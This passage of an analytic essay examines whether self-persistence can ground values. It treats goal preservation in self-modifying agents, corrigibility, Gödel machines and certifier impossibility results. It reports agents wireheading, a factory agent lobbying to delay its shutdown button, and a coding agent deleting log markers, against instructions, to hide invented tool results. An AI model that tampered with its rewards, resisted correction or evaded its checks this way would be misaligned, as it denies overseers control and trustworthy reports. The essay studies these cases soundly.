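The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* covers even more than the organisational account. It describes persisting systems as if they minimised variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising their sensory states are under a model of the world. For a fish, being on dry land is surprising in this sense, and a fish that persists mostly avoids it. According to Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, people have called the principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, and says that even its proponents accept this. The best answer is that a principle can be useful without being falsifiable. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020)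 compares the principle of least action in physics with an invented rule that the action is always a prime number. Either can fit any observed motion, but only least action gives simple equations. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* grants some of Byrnes's criticisms but denies that they are reasons to stop using the principle. This is a fair defence of a modelling tool, but it doesn't support calling the principle an imperative, because a description that fits everything that persists doesn't show that any of those things ought to persist.

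In *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone argues that self-perpetuation is the only real goal. Freestone's example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid and glows only when enough of its kind are nearby. The squid feeds the bacteria, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. Freestone argues that the glow exists because it helped the bacteria survive and copy their genes, so it would be backwards to treat survival as a by-product of glowing. More generally, a thing can perpetuate itself without any other goal, but it must last long enough to pursue one.

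Freestone admits it is a tautology that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. The further claim about goals is not a tautology, but the argument for it is weak. A precondition for every goal need not be a goal itself, let alone the only one. Every car journey requires fuel, but few people drive in order to have fuel. The bee also pursues a goal that doesn't require its survival. A commenter on the essay notes that many people want sex without wanting children, and Freestone replies that if enough people lived that way, humanity would start to disappear. That is true, but it concerns which people will exist later, not what these people want now.

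Suppose that half the households in a country care most about painting and half about trade. In each generation, every painting household is replaced by two households with the same values, and every trading household by three. After five generations, there are 243 trading households for every 32 painting ones, so about 88% of households care most about trade. If we swap the two growth rates and leave both ways of life unchanged, about 88% care most about painting instead. These percentages measure how common the values are, and they would be the same whether the values were good or bad.

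We need another premise to conclude that the more common values are better. One candidate is that lasting is good in itself, but this restates the persistence criterion, and selection gives no reason to believe it. Another is that lasting is evidence of some other good, such as the welfare of the people who hold the values. This is more plausible, but it holds only if selection has been strong and has favoured that good. Selection may not favour welfare, since a culture that sends its sons to conquer its neighbours may outlast a kinder one while leaving those sons worse off.

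The economist Robin Hanson used to rely on something like the evidential premise. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson on wanting to assume, as most people have, that a culture's existence suggests it "will probably do well by me". Hanson no longer trusts this. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises the reasoning. Competition between species produces more adaptation than competition within them, and the same is true of cultures. Over the last few centuries, many cultures have merged into a few, and war and famine have eliminated fewer of them. Change now happens mostly inside these large cultures, and little weeds out the harmful changes. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) adds that reason does not drive most of these rapid changes in norms. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that a culture's deepest values also change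 within a lifetime.

If Hanson is right, the survival of our present values is poor evidence that they are good for us. But it would not follow that adaptive values are better. A culture that prizes personal freedom might have 1.4 children per woman, when it needs about 2.1 to keep its numbers steady. Each generation would be two thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations about 13% of the population would be left. Its members would have reason to worry, because they care about freedom and few people would be left to enjoy or defend it. This seems to me the strongest case for Hanson's concern, and in it survival is a means of preserving freedom. The same people could reasonably refuse to raise the birth rate by abolishing that freedom.

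### Competition and imperfect copies

Competition may favour systems that spread their own kind without regard to any further values. A far-sighted agent that values something else, such as paintings, could gather resources for a century as ruthlessly as its rivals and then spend them on what it values. This works only if its later self and its successors still care about paintings, and making sure of that takes time and resources. An agent that is content for any successor to have power can skip the checks and expand faster.

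Descendants need not be exact copies to count as an agent's own kind. Suppose a careful agent checks every successor and produces two per generation, both with its values. A looser agent produces three, of which on average 80% resemble it closely enough to count as its kind, or 2.4 per generation. After ten generations, the careful agent has 1,024 descendants of its kind and the looser one has about 6,300. If only 60% of the looser agent's successors resembled it, it would have about 360, fewer than the careful agent. The best level of fidelity depends on how much checking reduces the number of successors, and it can be well short of perfect.

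The pressure would weaken if faithful copying took few resources, as it might for software, or if one agent could stop others from competing, though parts of that agent might still compete with one another. Where the pressure remains, rivals that let their values drift can gain an advantage over an agent that insists on exact preservation, as the survival agent does.

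## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

An agent can have a good reason to protect its framework without valuing the framework itself. In an example from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an agent loves books, and an arsonist wants to reprogram it to burn them. If the arsonist succeeds, the agent will burn books for the rest of its existence, which is terrible by its present values. It therefore has a reason to guard those values for the sake of the books. Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions for reasons like this, whatever they value.

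Bostrom's version of the argument covers only final goals, the things an agent values for their own sake. Agents should often change their other goals. If the book lover learns that damp destroys more books than fire, it should spend less on extinguishers and more on dehumidifiers.

The book lover's objective, unlike the survival agent's, doesn't have to mention the agent's own code. The book lover protects its values for the same reason it might protect the library roof, so its objective isn't circular.

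### Goals that recommend their own replacement

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function physically takes up space and other agents may be able to read it. An agent may delete parts of the function that take too many resources to store, as Bostrom also noted. It may also change the function to deter others, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. For example, a trader could give itself a strong desire to punish thieves, even at a loss, and let thieves inspect its code. Thieves who see that the threat is sincere stay away, so the trader may end up with more money than if it had kept caring only about money.

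The remaining exception is an agent with a goal about its own goal. Its utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero, so it does best to overwrite the stored function with one that always returns zero. Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a system, but it shows that self-reference alone doesn't favour persistence. Its objective is entirely about its own framework, as the survival agent's is, but it does best by getting rid of that framework rather than keeping it.

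Bostrom gives a more familiar case. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in their values as part of it. Either way, their present values approve of the change.

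### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt and colleagues turn the argument for goal preservation into theorems. They write the two-part actions of their model as

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; p_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ acts on the world, and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A name could be a computer program that an interpreter turns into a policy. If the agent instead selects a utility function $u_{t+1}$, it then follows a policy that is optimal under that function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any available change at any step, that it knows what each change will do, and that nobody else can change it.

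The distinction between a policy and its name is necessary because some policies cannot have names. Suppose that every policy had a name, and let D be a policy that, after the agent's first step, always acts on the world differently from how the policy the agent has just selected would act. D then differs from every named policy in the situation where the agent has just selected that policy. So D has no name, which contradicts the supposition. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting, since if the agent could select every policy, there would have to be more policies than there are.

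The impossible framework N, which approved of exactly those frameworks that do not approve of themselves, relied on the same trick. D is less troublesome because it exists, and the agent just can't select it. The missing names don't affect the main results either, since Everitt and colleagues prove that we can always add a name for an optimal policy. That policy takes the best available action in the world and selects its own name again at every step. Because a name is only a label, the policy doesn't need to contain a copy of itself.

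A more important assumption is *modification-independence*, which means that the agent's utility and beliefs depend on what it does to the world and what it observes, but not on how it has modified itself. The survival agent violates this assumption, because its utility is 1 only while its code is intact. Designers could likewise make an agent dislike changing itself, but they would then need a way to permit useful changes, such as faster code. Even then, Omohundro points out, an agent that hates editing its source code could still build another agent to do what it cannot, or add a layer of software on top of the old code and edit that.

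### Three ways to score a change

An agent that is considering a change to itself needs to know which utility function will score the future, and which policy will be making the choices. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ on these points. Let $Q$ be the value of an action, $h_t$ the history once the agent has taken the action and received the next percept, and $V^{\pi}$ the value of continuing from there with policy $\pi$:

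$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma\, V^{\text{hedonistic},\,\pi}(h_t)\right] \\
Q_t^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_t) + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{ignorant},\,\pi}(h_t)\right] \\
Q_t^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_t) + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{realistic},\,\pi_{t+1}}(h_t)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The *hedonistic* agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then, so it aims for high scores from its future utility functions, whatever those functions reward. The *ignorant* agent scores the whole future with its current function, $u_t$, but predicts that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions even if it has just selected a different one. The *realistic* agent also scores the whole future with $u_t$, and correctly predicts that the policy it selects, $\pi_{t+1}$, will take over.

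Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its utility function returns the latest reward. The designers hope the agent will play good chess, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

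Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, so that a constant amount per step is worth ten times that amount in total. Suppose also that honest play earns 0.6 per step on average, but that the agent would earn only 0.1 after the switch, because it would no longer care which moves it made. Counting from the step at which the new function takes effect, the three agents evaluate the switch like this:

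| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its function |

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice to any environment. No step can be worth more than 1, so with this discount factor no plan can be worth more than 10. A policy that always selects "always 1" reaches that maximum, so it is optimal for a hedonistic agent. After the switch, the agent's moves on the chessboard don't affect its score. However, it would lose out if someone restored the old function, so it may end up caring only about preventing this, which would mean protecting a framework its designers never intended. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop, but add that it might not care about being shut down.

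An ignorant agent is indifferent between any two plans that differ only in the self-modification they make now (Theorem 15). The agent expects its current policy to choose all its later moves, whatever modification it selects, and neither its utility nor its beliefs depend on modifications. It therefore predicts the same future and the same score for both plans, and may choose the worse one. In the example, it expects a score of 6 from switching but gets 1.

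By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the initial utility function, $u_1$. To prove this, suppose the current policy is optimal but selects a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept, such as an unusual reply by the opponent. Keeping the initial policy would be at least as good after every percept, and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, keeping the initial policy has a strictly higher expected value. An optimal policy would therefore select only an optimal successor, and the same reasoning applies to whatever that successor selects.

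This guarantee holds only on the path the agent actually takes. If the chess agent opens by moving its king's pawn, it could also select a successor that resigns whenever the opening move was the queen's pawn. That flaw never matters in the model, but in a real machine a fault might turn one move into another and leave the agent in a game for which its policy could be terrible.

### Whether present goals should judge the future

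The realistic agent keeps its goal because it evaluates the future with its present utility function. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time, so once it has abandoned the goal, failing to achieve it is no longer instrumentally irrational.

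A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* tests this with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints for the whole first day but does not press the button, so she never finishes. On the paper's account, Marian is never irrational, since she worked towards the goal while she had it and no longer had it on the second day. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

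The critic seems to be right about Marian. She wants a blue wall, and on the first day she can foresee that she won't get one. She doesn't merely want to avoid failing at whatever goals she has. An agent that wanted only that could drop a goal without loss, so it would be closer to the hedonistic agent, though not the same. The hedonistic agent gains by switching to an easy goal, while Southan and colleagues claim only that abandoning a goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. They do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

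Another participant in the discussion puts the disagreement in symbols. An agent that maximises the sum of $V_{t_0}(s_t)$ scores every later state $s_t$ with the values it has at the start, $t_0$, and so has a reason to preserve them. An agent that maximises the sum of $V_t(s_t)$ scores each state with the values it has at that time, and would change to values that are easier to satisfy. Both agents may start out valuing the same thing, such as blue walls, so knowing what an agent values isn't enough to predict whether it will protect those values. Omohundro's statement that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility" supports goal preservation only if "your utility" refers to the present function throughout.

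### What the yardstick settles in advance

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the total utility it can actually expect, according to $u_1$. The realistic agent maximises exactly this quantity, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". If we instead scored each chess agent by the utility function it has at the time, the ranking would reverse, with the hedonistic agent getting 10 and the realistic one 6.

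We can't tell from the theorems which standard is right. Everitt and colleagues use $u_1$ because they assume it captures what the designers want, which is a reason from outside the agent. The persistence criterion provides no comparable reason to prefer $u_1$. Once the hedonistic agent has switched, its framework includes "always 1", and it would succeed by that criterion if it kept the new framework forever.

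Still, Theorem 16 adds something to the definition of performance. The initial policy chooses only the first action, and each later action comes from a policy that an earlier one selected. The theorem shows that even a long series of such selections preserves the quality of the initial policy, which isn't obvious. This holds for every optimal initial policy, however the agent breaks ties.

The agent's framework may still not survive, because a realistic agent may change its code, its policy and even its utility function, as long as its actions remain optimal by $u_1$. The chess agent could halve its utility function, because this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It could even adopt a function that rewards only the moves that some optimal policy prescribes. Its successor would then win just as often without caring about winning. If the framework has to keep the same values, the persistence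 criterion would count this as a failure, even though the successor's actions are still optimal by $u_1$.

The lover of paintings, A, could save more paintings by turning into C, an agent that cared only about money. This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because the theorem's assumptions exclude such cases. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the change would never be a strict improvement, because A could do whatever C does, including sponsoring conservation for profit, while still valuing paintings. Nor could other people treat A better for having C's values, because modification-independence means that what the agent observes can't depend on its values. The same assumption rules out thieves being deterred by a trader's vengefulness. An agent with goals about its own goals violates the assumption about utility, and the model ignores storage costs. We can therefore use the theorem's assumptions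 to work out when to expect exceptions.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result, assuming that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Such an agent always has a best action that leaves its policy unchanged. A strictly better policy would have to make a strictly better choice after some later observation, but the agent's own policy already makes the best choice after every observation.

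Hibbard defends the rule about strict improvements by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing itself for no gain. But his result depends heavily on that rule. With the rule in place, even the ignorant chess agent would leave itself alone, because switching looks no better than keeping its function. Everitt and colleagues therefore take Hibbard's result to show only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Theorem 16 is more useful for safety because it means that none of a realistic agent's optimal policies will make a harmful change.

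Even so, an agent can cheat without changing its utility function. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, so it could tamper with the program that awards the reward, much as Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can increase the number directly, but it gains nothing by doing so if its utility depends on the games themselves.

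Hibbard tries to define utility in this second way, using a model of the world that the agent infers from its actions and observations. He compares this with caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He infers from the quiet in the house that they are resting in the kitchen, and because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are. He shows that agents in two small artificial worlds avoid deluding themselves, but does not prove this for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they care about in terms that the agent can match to something in its model, and the match may fail.

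### Small errors that grow

Real agents do not find the optimal policy, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that Theorem 16 can fail badly for agents that are only nearly optimal. They consider an agent whose initial policy falls short of the best possible expected total by at most a small amount, $\varepsilon$. The policies that the agent selects may be much worse. By step $t$, the agent may expect to lose as much as

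$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

of the utility that was still available from that step onwards. The second term is the most that any agent could lose. The first grows exponentially because a loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ as much when the agent evaluates it at the start.

In the chess example, with a discount factor of 0.9, honest play worth 6 and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, the agent could play properly for 39 steps, then hand over to a successor that loses every game, and still be within the limit. The loss is 0.9³⁹ × 6, or slightly less than 0.1, when valued from the start, but the full 6 when valued at step 40. Tětek and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that their bound is nearly exact, with a series of policies in which each selects the next and all the policies after a certain point act badly.

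Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If the designers really care so little about step 40, they have lost almost nothing. But they may have added the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and then they could lose most of what they wanted. Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. The bound describes the worst case, though, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent will do this badly.

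The paper contrasts this agent with one that cannot modify itself and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The comparison is fair only if the fixed agent remains that accurate at every step, because a fixed policy could also play well for 39 steps and badly afterwards. Self-modification adds the possibility that an agent with a good decision procedure replaces it with a bad one, after which nothing guarantees accuracy.

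Errors in what the agent knows or values, by contrast, cause a loss that stays bounded however long the agent runs. Tětek and colleagues prove that if the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities it gives to its next percept could lose it up to about 1.65. The loss from using the wrong discount factor is also bounded.

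By Theorem 16, an agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function adopts only successors that do the same, so the error stays the same size. This is reassuring only if the error is small, since the same mechanism would also preserve a large one.

### Agents that resist correction

People who build an agent may discover only later that they gave it the wrong utility function. Letting them fix it usually lowers expected utility as measured by the original function, so Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist. They add that if designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Similarly, if designers make the agent occasionally try unpromising actions in order to explore, it may remove this habit because exploring lowers its expected utility.

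An agent is *corrigible* if it does not resist when authorised people try to change its goals or switch it off. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, illustrates the difficulty of making an agent corrigible with one that runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Each electric car earns it a reward of 1. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. They will press it at the end of step 6 unless the agent intervenes, which it can do by building only nine petrol cars per step and using the remaining capacity to lobby for a delay.

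If one round of lobbying delays the button press by one step, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and gains a step in which the factory earns 20 instead of 10. The agent therefore lobbies to delay the press, although it obeys the button once people have pressed it. In one set of Holtman's simulations, the incentive to lobby disappears when an electric car earns exactly 2 after the button is pressed. At 2.5, the agent lobbies to have the button pressed sooner. The designers would need to know the exact figure before they started the agent. If they set it later, the agent could lobby over the figure too.

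Holtman adopts five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should not try to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues showed that the designs they considered failed the requirement about building other agents. Holtman proposes a safety layer that builds on Stuart Armstrong's idea that the agent can calculate the balancing reward when someone presses the button. Holtman proves that agents with this layer meet all five requirements in a large class of worlds, excluding those with forces hostile enough to break the layer.

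These agents have an incentive to protect the main parts of the safety layer, because their utility function now includes it. Goal preservation therefore helps the designers if they got the layer right, but they may not have. In later work, Holtman describes an agent that provably satisfies all five requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

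## The Gödel machine and the need for a proof before each change

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows what each change to itself will do. Real agents usually don't know this, and Tětek and colleagues show how small errors can lead to much worse successors. One safeguard is to let an agent change itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designs a machine that follows this rule and names it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

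### How the machine works

A Gödel machine is a computer whose program has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful changes to the whole program, itself included. A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

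Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the last one. Searching for proofs uses up steps, so this function already accounts for the time the search takes.

The machine also starts with axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, by specifying how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial program, including the proof searcher;
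- the environment, for example by listing the probability distributions that its inputs might come from;
- the rewards, the costs and the utility function.

The axioms also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. The program can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can.

The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs. These programs can add to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something they read in the machine's memory, so they can't insert an invalid step. The searcher gives each program an initial probability $P$ and works in phases, allowing it up to $2^iP$ steps in phase $i$. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets up to 4 steps in phase 5 and 8 in phase 6, so even an unlikely program eventually gets enough time to finish.

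The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved a statement of the form

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1),$$

where $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present program, which goes on looking for other rewrites. If it does switch, the new code can replace anything in the old program, including the proof searcher and the rule that demands proofs.

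### What "optimal" means

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem (Theorem 4.1), any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite worth 110 in total, and further searching would find one worth 125 after accounting for the delay. The first rewrite is an improvement, but the machine can't prove that it is better than waiting, so it keeps searching. If further searching would lead to only 105, the machine can switch at once.

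However, the comparison covers only programs that the present searcher would go on to find. The theorem doesn't rule out a program worth 200 that the searcher would never find. The theorem also covers only the changes the machine makes, so it holds trivially for a machine whose axioms are too weak to prove any change useful.

The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine needs true axioms to be sure of a real gain. Suppose one of its axioms is that each press of a lever yields a reward of 3, when in fact it yields none. The machine may prove that it should press the lever forever and delete the rest of its software to press faster. If it did, it would lose its proof searcher and could never correct the mistake. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine may make itself dumb in this way when that really does maximise reward.

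If the machine kept the searcher and recorded that no reward had arrived, its observations would contradict its axioms. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any rewrite was an improvement. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an event with a probability below 1 may not happen.

### Approval by the present utility function

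The machine can also rewrite its utility function. Schmidhuber addresses the worry that it might adopt a bogus function that gives huge rewards by saying that it must first prove the switch useful by its present function. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues also judges changes by its present utility function. But for the Gödel machine, a single proof must also account for every later rewrite that the change makes possible, because those rewrites affect the utility of switching. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate procedure to approve changes to its approval procedure.

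The Gödel machine's standard for judging changes is circular. The machine can replace both its original code and its original utility function, but each version must approve the next, and the first version has only its own approval. The objective is still well defined, since the designers write down the axioms and the utility function before the machine starts. But if that utility function measures sales, the machine will judge every change by sales, and no proof it finds can show that sales were worth pursuing. "Optimal" therefore means optimal given the machine's initial utility function, axioms and searcher.

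A machine that replaces its proof searcher may need to rely on proofs that the new searcher has not yet produced. Löb's theorem makes this hard to justify, because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

### A program that is good only if rejected

Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system that has a listable set of axioms and is strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved. The usefulness of a particular rewrite could be one of these unprovable truths, and a Gödel machine has to ignore such a rewrite. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a tool because it worked when they tried it, without proving anything.

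Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic procedure could recognise every real improvement and nothing else. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A *certifier* $V$ is a procedure that always halts and either approves or rejects replacing program $p$ with program $q$. It is *sound* if it approves only improvements, and *complete* if it approves all of them.

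No certifier is both. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program $q$ can run the certifier on itself and do the opposite of what the certifier expects:

$$\varphi_q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ approves replacing } p \text{ by } q \\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects it.} \end{cases}$$

If the certifier approves $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no better than $p$, so the certifier isn't sound. If the certifier rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the certifier isn't complete. The construction resembles the impossible framework N, except that $q$ exists for any certifier, and a certifier that is both sound and complete cannot exist.

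As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to a result that Henry Rice published in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. The new proof also constructs a program that defeats each certifier, and it extends to some ways around the problem:

- A searcher that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, can also fail. The list can consist of copies of $p$ and one program that is an improvement only if the searcher doesn't choose it.
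- A certifier that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time fares no better. Since it always halts, an ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and take the majority answer, which would make it a perfect certifier.
- Keeping the certifier's code secret makes $q$ harder to find, but $q$ still exists.

The theorems don't apply to a procedure that consults a human, because such a procedure isn't computable in this model. The human could still judge incorrectly.

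### What escapes the proof

A certifier can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by approving every change. It is more useful to approve a change only when it comes with a valid proof, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a certifier, if sound, must miss infinitely many improvements. One way for the old program to score 0 is to run forever, and no procedure can list all the programs that do so. But a procedure can list every change that has a valid proof. If only finitely many improvements lacked valid proofs, we could add them to this list and get a complete list of improvements, which cannot exist.

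This argument works only if programs can run without limit. Schmidhuber had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The reply is fair, but in practice the machine must still find a proof before its time runs out.

Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees hold again if the score counts only what a program does within $T$ steps and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals. The searcher runs each proposal for $T$ steps and picks one that improves the score. The trick with $q$ no longer works because $q$ would have to run the searcher inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps.

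But the time limit creates a different problem. Suppose that a program faces ten tasks and that the test counts only fast correct answers. Each update makes one slow answer fast and gets another task wrong:

| Updates so far | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
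| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A certifier that judged the test score perfectly would approve all five updates, even though the true score fell by half. The certifier isn't deceived, and the definitions of both scores stay the same. Keeping the standard fixed therefore doesn't prevent this drift if the standard leaves out something that matters. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest running one occasionally.

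### Whether a guarantee survives the next change

One could instead verify that a system is safe now and ask whether it will still be safe after it changes itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification by a computable function $\Phi$ that turns every program $x$ into its successor $\Phi(x)$. A safety property $P$ is a set of functions, and a program is safe if the function it computes is in $P$. Gumbau Mezquita keeps $P$ fixed because any system would pass a standard that changed to match its behavior.

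The main result (Theorem 7) makes three assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function.
- A program that never gives any output is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set

$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\},$$

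which contains the programs whose safety status stays the same after one change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's status. By the first assumption, this property depends only on the function that a program computes. The program with no output has the property and the program in the third assumption lacks it, so no algorithm can decide it in general.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will remain so, but the paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. Let "safe" mean giving an answer to every input, and let each successor keep the old program's answer to input 0 and answer no other input. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe. It can't decide whether a program is safe in the first place.

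The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose a successor copies the old program's answers until the old program answers 1, then gives no answer to that input or any later one. Suppose also that the old program answers 1 to input $n$ if a chosen computation halts after exactly $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The old program answers every input, so it is safe, but its successor is safe only if the computation never halts. Predicting in every case whether the successor is safe would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

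Restricting how a system changes itself can avoid the difficulty. If designers allow only a small set of changes they know to be harmless, the third assumption fails. A system can also stop after each change and wait for a new check, although the check may be slow or incomplete. A change that affects only speed or layout, and not the function the system computes, can't affect safety in this sense. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system limited to such changes would no longer be general. That seems too strong, because a single fixed function from histories to actions can describe an agent that learns a great deal.

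### Benchmark tests instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) holds that most changes cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the language model that runs the agent. The paper therefore replaces the proof with an experiment.

Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and code for using it. The model stays fixed, but the agent can edit the code. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on the benchmark and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents can't modify the procedure that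 selects parents and maintains the archive.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search was larger, from 14.0% to 38.0%, which suggests that the search partly fitted those tasks. Some of the improvement carried over from one benchmark to the other. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

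Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. A Gödel machine could in principle have accepted them, but only after proving that they would lead to something better.

The benchmark removes the circularity because the agent doesn't judge itself by its own standard, but the agent may still influence the evidence. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing results for tools they hadn't run. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it used a tool, and the scoring program flagged a result as invented if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers, and continued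 to invent results.

The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. The hidden program still relied on a log written by code that the agent could edit, much as Omohundro's chess robot could edit its own count of wins.

### Who checks the benchmark

A later system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also lets agents edit the procedure for proposing changes, but keeps the evaluation fixed. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's. Its score on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers rose from 0% to 71%, partly because it learned to give answers in the required format.

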